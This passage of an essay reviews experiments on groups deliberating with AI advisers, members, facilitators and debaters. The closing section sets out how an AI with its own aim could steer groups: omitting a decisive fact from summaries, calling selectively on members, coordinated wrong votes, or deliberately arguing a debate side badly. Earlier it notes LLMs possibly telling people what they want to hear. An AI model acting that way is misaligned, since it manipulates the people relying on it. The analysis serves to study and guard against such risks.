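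The "AI" was a script the researchers wrote. Its first nine answers were right, to build trust, but six of the remaining ten were wrong. The groups appeared to rely on it less than the individuals did. The researchers conclude that discussion with other people improved performance more than the AI did, and that groups did better than individuals who had the AI's help.

These results are encouraging because discussion would have to stop false answers that come with plausible explanations. But six groups are very few, the script could not argue back or adapt its explanation to the listener, and the puzzles had provable answers. Researchers would also need to compare the groups with nominal groups of four people who had each seen the AI's answers to show that discussion itself exposed the AI's errors.

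The other experiment had many more participants and used a question that nobody could settle by proof. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and number of earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

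The groups followed the program's predictions more often than individuals did, whether those predictions were right or wrong, but their decisions were about as accurate. In the chat logs, members used the program's prediction as a starting point and sometimes to settle disagreements, which may explain why the groups relied on it so much. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on it less but were no more accurate.

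When groups did reject a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same. Discussion may therefore make people more confident in overruling an AI once they have a reason to, even if it does not help them find one.

The contrast between the experiments fits the evidence on groups without AI, because the logic puzzles had provable answers and the questions about defendants did not. A group that disagrees about a defendant may see no better way to decide than to consult the program. But the experiments also differed in other ways. COMPAS gave a prediction without an argument, participants met in person in one experiment and typed in the other, and one experiment had only six groups. A better test would give the same groups both kinds of question and use the same AI for both.

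### How AI conversations compare with deliberative polls

On political questions, it is hard even to say what would count as discussion correcting an AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging the AI's influence by whether it resembles the influence of careful discussion among citizens, with deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

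The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They asked 4,088 people for their opinions on some of the proposals before and after a conversation with an LLM. A quarter of them talked about travel instead, as a control. The LLMs had no instructions to persuade anyone.

People who talked about the proposals tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in the deliberative polls. The control group did not, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice cannot explain the similarity. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence is broadly desirable.

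This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because there is no agreed set of correct policy views to check people's answers against. If the polls moved people toward better views, a similar shift after talking to an AI is good news. But the AI and the polls could also have moved people in the same mistaken direction, perhaps because the briefing materials and the AI's training data left out the same facts. The researchers acknowledge that whoever chooses the briefing materials cannot be entirely neutral, and that an AI might sometimes be right to influence people differently from a poll. Since the models were not trying to mislead anyone, the experiment also cannot show what discussion would do to a false argument.

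Hewitt and colleagues did find one difference between talking to an AI and talking to other people. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it did not shrink after conversations with an LLM. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after these conversations, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. They suggest that LLMs may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they did not test this explanation.

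If they are right, people who consult an AI alone will miss some of their opponents' objections, which a later discussion with those opponents could supply. The discussion would have to include people who disagree, because members of a like-minded group who have each heard an AI agree with them would bring even more arguments for the same side.

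## What happens when an AI takes part in the discussion

In the experiments on logic puzzles and criminal defendants, the AI gave its answer and the group then discussed it without the AI. An LLM can also follow a conversation and write messages during it. It might join as another member with its own view, adding arguments and perhaps a vote. As a facilitator, it would manage the conversation without taking sides and influence which facts come up. It could also argue against what people believe, supplying criticism that the group may lack.

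### An AI as a member

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and LLM agents together in groups of 24. The agents took part on the same terms as the people. The members played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, the software paired them at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape. Both partners described it in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people earned more when the sentences were more similar, and they knew that any partner might be an AI.

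In the group without agents, the final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical. Similarity was 8 percent higher with three agents among the 24 members, 23 percent lower with eight, and 15 percent lower with 12. With 18 agents it was 0.73, but the group had settled on a different kind of description. People in the group with three agents mostly compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares.

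Chen and colleagues suggest that a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, while many agents draw the people toward the agents' own descriptions. But judging by the number of participants, each share of agents was tested with only one group, so the ups and downs in the results may partly reflect differences between the five groups.

Some of the agents' influence came from persistence. Their descriptions were more alike at the start than the people's were, and they changed them less. In another group with eight agents, the researchers told the agents to keep their own wording. Agreement fell by a further 10 percent, but a measure of the agents' influence on the group's ideas, relative to their influence on its vocabulary, more than doubled. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence on the ideas and no detectable effect on agreement. A stubborn minority may therefore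 make it harder for a group to agree while having more influence on what the group ends up believing.

However, the task was only to agree on a description. "Rabbit" is no more correct than "triangles," so nobody could show that either was wrong. Copying a partner was also a sensible way to earn money. The experiment therefore shows how a way of speaking spreads, but not whether people would copy an agent's false claim if they had a reason to reject it.

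The similarity between agents would matter in a factual discussion too, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a group of five decides by majority, and each member is right 60 percent of the time. If the members judge independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If three of them are copies of one model and always agree, they control the vote, and the group is right only 60 percent of the time.

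People might protect themselves by being wary of AI members. After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each participant nine of their own exchanges and asked whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and how willingly they would adopt the partner's description. In groups where at most half the members were agents, people were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. In the group with 18 agents they were more willing, but that group had only six people. The questionnaire didn't measure choices made during the game, and people may have attributed a description to an AI because they disliked it. Even if the reluctance is real, it would filter arguments badly, because it depends on who people think is speaking and would lead them to reject an AI's good arguments along with its bad ones.

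The experiments with defendants and logic puzzles had conflicting results on whether groups resist a mistaken AI better than individuals do. An AI that joins a faction may also add to the pressure to conform. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people gave in to a smaller majority if it included an LLM. By the same logic, an AI that sided with a lone dissenter might help that person resist the majority.

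### Two facilitators, two results

An AI can facilitate a discussion without having an opinion about the answer. It can ask quiet members what they know and keep track of what others have said. This should help most with a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling their private facts. Two large experiments tested this with LLMs and got different results.

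In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Members of each group typed messages to each other for ten minutes. Some groups had no help, some first saw a reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and the rest had GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, asking members to contribute and keeping a tally of each city's pros and cons.

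Groups with the LLM mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the LLM, compared with 39 percent of those without help. Human facilitators did not significantly increase the number of facts mentioned, perhaps because they called on individual members much less often than the LLM did.

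But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of groups with the LLM, 23 percent chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without help. The difference could be due to chance, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the LLM's effect runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Many groups had heard enough to choose correctly. Alsobay and colleagues gave each city a point for every advantage mentioned in the discussion and subtracted one for every drawback. By this count, the best city would have won in 63 percent of the groups with the LLM. At least 40 percent of those groups therefore chose another city even though the facts they had shared favored the best one. Everyone's initial information had favored the same wrong city, and facts about that city were linked almost twice as strongly to the groups' choices as facts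 about the best one. Members may have kept judging new facts in light of their first impression.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with 138 groups of three in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Each group chose one of three candidates for a professorship, based on ten attributes rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". All three members knew four of the attributes, and each privately knew two more. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and the members earned a bonus if all three voted for that person.

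The facilitator was GPT-5. Whenever someone posted a message, the system scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for usefulness: summarizing the discussion, encouraging someone to contribute, and playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that kind of message. In some groups everyone saw these messages, and in others each member had a private assistant. The candidates' ratings were not in GPT-5's input unless someone mentioned them.

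All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of the groups without help and in 56.5 percent of the groups with either kind of facilitator. The main differences between the two experiments were:

| | Choosing a city | Choosing a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Members per group | Five | Three |
| Initial information | Favored the same wrong city for everyone | Favored a different candidate for each member, including the right one |
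| How to compare the options | Members weighed the pros and cons themselves | Members counted exceptional ratings |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it wrote | Every 90 seconds and when someone addressed it | When it judged a message useful |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Correct without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the LLM | 23% | 56.5% |

The task probably explains much of the difference. In the hiring experiment, each member began with a favorite who had three exceptional ratings. The right candidate also had a fourth, for collaborations, but only one member knew about it, and that member preferred somebody else. If she mentioned it, a member who already favored the right candidate would know of all four ratings and could prove the answer to the others. The groups choosing a city needed several facts to overturn a preference that everyone shared, and they had no agreed rule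 for weighing those facts. By Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, the right candidate was much easier to demonstrate than the right city.

The facilitator's summaries also suited the hiring task unusually well. GPT-5's instructions included an example summary that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, as members had to do to find the answer. When it wrote to the whole group, its instructions also listed which member knew about which attributes, whereas a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would rarely know whom to ask for a missing fact.

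Sharing more facts does not fully explain the improvement either. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the right candidate, and groups whose facilitator addressed everyone mentioned 2.3. Groups with private assistants mentioned only 1.9, and chance could explain the difference from 1.7, but they were right as often as the groups with a facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private assistants may have helped members make better use of the facts they had.

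Some of the improvement may reflect more agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote more than fourfold. If, for illustration, 60 percent of the groups without help had been unanimous, about 86 percent of the groups with private assistants would have been too. Among unanimous groups, the share that chose the right candidate would then have risen from 54 to 66 percent, half the reported gain.

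The effects of the newer model, its better timing and the devil's advocate are harder to separate because they all changed at once. Researchers could investigate by giving GPT-5 and the same instructions to groups choosing a city. If those groups still preferred the wrong city, the task would be the likely reason.

### Better conversations without better answers

Some AI facilitators only ask questions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, tested one with 49 freelancers, who read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify which paragraph in each had been written by GPT-2 or GPT-3.5. The researchers built the chatbot partly from the recorded conversations about the Wason card task. It asked people to explain their reasoning or respond to each other, without hinting at the answer.

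Everyone first judged the articles alone, then discussed them in groups of two or three. Members' accuracy rose from 46 to 55 percent in groups without the chatbot and from 49 to 57 percent in groups with it. Lee and colleagues report that the groups with the chatbot improved slightly more, but their figures show gains of 8.9 percentage points without it and 8.7 with it. The groups with the chatbot finished slightly more accurate, but they also started higher, and chance could explain the final difference (p = 0.482). People saw the same articles both times, so some of the improvement in both kinds of group may have come from a second reading.

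The chatbot did seem to improve the conversations. Members took part more evenly and gave more reasons, and more varied ones. But this made no detectable difference to accuracy, which fits Burdea and Woon's finding that groups judging political claims were no more accurate when more of their messages contained facts or arguments. Asking for reasons may not help if nobody knows what AI-written text looks like. The paragraphs came from models that are now old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well people would recognize current AI writing.

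An AI can also prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might think. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

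The researchers used an LLM to score the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (a standardized difference of 0.31) and groups that had reflected alone (0.27). The benefit was detectable only in groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

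This fits the argumentative theory, which implies that people need someone to disagree with them. The study also found that people who reflected without the chatbot ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than people who had watched the video, which fits the theory too. But the scores measure the quality of talk, not accuracy. The chatbot and the scorer were also the same model, so participants might have picked up a way of arguing that the model happened to rate highly. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another LLM and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

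Talking to the chatbot changed people's opinions earlier, but not more overall. About 30 percent of the participants who talked to it adjusted their opinion before the discussion, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video, but by the end opinions had changed by about the same amount in all three conditions. Participants who had used the chatbot may already have considered some of the objections that others first heard from their group.

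De Jong and colleagues propose going further, in an article that argues for the idea but reports no experiment of its own. They would have people form an opinion alone, use an LLM to strengthen their case, and then have the LLM attack it. Everyone would arrive at the discussion with a well-prepared argument for others to criticize. The second step is risky because the LLM would strengthen false arguments as readily as sound ones. If it helps everyone equally, listeners may no longer be able to recognize the weaker argument by its clumsiness. The plan therefore depends on the other members knowing enough to find flaws that good writing conceals.

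### An AI that argues the other side

De Jong and colleagues doubt that an LLM should be the challenger in the discussion itself. They argue that its objections seem artificial because it has no real stake in the outcome, and that people may defer to it instead of thinking for themselves. An experiment with individual judges suggests that deference is the greater danger and that a second AI can reduce it.

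In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about Covid-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. In some sessions, a judge questioned one AI, which argued for the correct answer about half of the time. In others, two AIs argued against each other, one for each answer. All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges recorded an answer before and after three rounds of argument, and they did not discuss the claims with other people.

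With two AIs, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With one, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The averages conceal how much depended on whether the single AI was right. For the judges with mainstream views, the results were:

| | One AI arguing for the right answer | One AI arguing for the wrong answer | Two AIs, one on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who were right at first and stayed right | 91% | 39% | 87% |
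| Judges who were wrong at first and became right | 78% | 9% | 43% |

A false argument from one AI did far less damage when the judge also heard a second AI argue for the truth. But judges who had started out wrong were less likely to correct themselves after a debate than after hearing only the right side.

A debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is reliable. Across all the judges, final accuracy was about 84 percent when the single AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If it is right with probability p, judges should be right with probability

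0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

Hearing an AI alone leads to higher accuracy than the 70 percent reached after a debate only if the AI is right more than about 70 percent of the time. By this estimate, people who knew that an AI was right nine times out of ten would do better to hear it alone.

The advantage of debate was clear among judges with mainstream views. Among skeptical judges it was smaller (69 percent against 64 percent), and chance could explain it. The experiment had no condition in which people judged the claims twice without an AI, so some of the improvement after the debates may have come from thinking about the claims a second time. Each judge also took part in several sessions, which gives less information than the same number of sessions with different people.

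An AI opponent should add more to a group in which everyone agrees than to one whose members disagree, which already has people to argue each side. The devil's advocate in the hiring experiment was meant for groups that agreed, but it was told to challenge any consensus, including a correct one. This would help only if groups with the right answer could defend it better than groups with a wrong answer could defend theirs. That was likely in this experiment because members could count the ratings. On a question that nobody can settle by proof, a skilled devil's advocate might talk a group out of a correct answer.

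### When the AI has its own aim

None of these AIs had the goal of leading the groups to a particular conclusion. A company might build one that does, for instance to favor its own product, and an AI might also develop aims that nobody intended. The closest evidence comes from facilitators that changed what groups decided without instructions to do so.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 879 people who discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of its two studies, groups had five minutes for each discussion, with or without an LLM facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one version and 3.8 points lower with another.

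The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated divisions that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and so made them seem more acceptable. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so another experiment would have to confirm the effect. There was also no correct way to divide the money. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although members did not take part more equally. People may therefore not notice a facilitator's influence, and may even trust the process more.

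A facilitator with a preferred option could do more harm by leaving things out. In the hiring task, the right candidate was ahead by a single exceptional rating. A summary that omitted that rating would show all three candidates tied, even if every statement in it were true. The member who had mentioned the rating might notice, but only if she compared the summary with what she had said. A facilitator could also call on the members whose facts supported its preferred option. GPT-4o would have had many opportunities to do this, since it addressed a particular person in about two thirds of its messages to the groups choosing a city.

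Having the AI post every message to the whole group would offer some protection, because anyone could correct a misleading summary in front of the others, whereas private assistants could give each member a different account. Córdova and colleagues found that groups chose the right candidate equally often with either version and that participants liked the public one better, so in their task a group would have lost nothing by choosing the public version for its safety.

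An AI with its own aim would do the most damage in groups that decide by vote. Suppose three people are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right 65 percent of the time. If two AIs join and always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three people are, which happens 22 percent of the time. But if anyone with the right answer can prove it to the other two people, and the three ignore the AIs' votes, the group needs only one person to be right, which happens 94 percent of the time. An AI could still lower that figure by confusing people about the proof.

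An AI arguing the true side of a debate could mislead a group by deliberately arguing it badly. People would then believe they had considered both sides. At worst, the debate would be no better than hearing a single AI argue for the wrong answer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, only 37 percent of judges were right after hearing such an argument. Using models from two companies would make the AIs less likely to coordinate, though both might still overlook the same argument. Group members could also try to argue the losing side themselves before accepting the result, and they would do this better if one of them believed that side.
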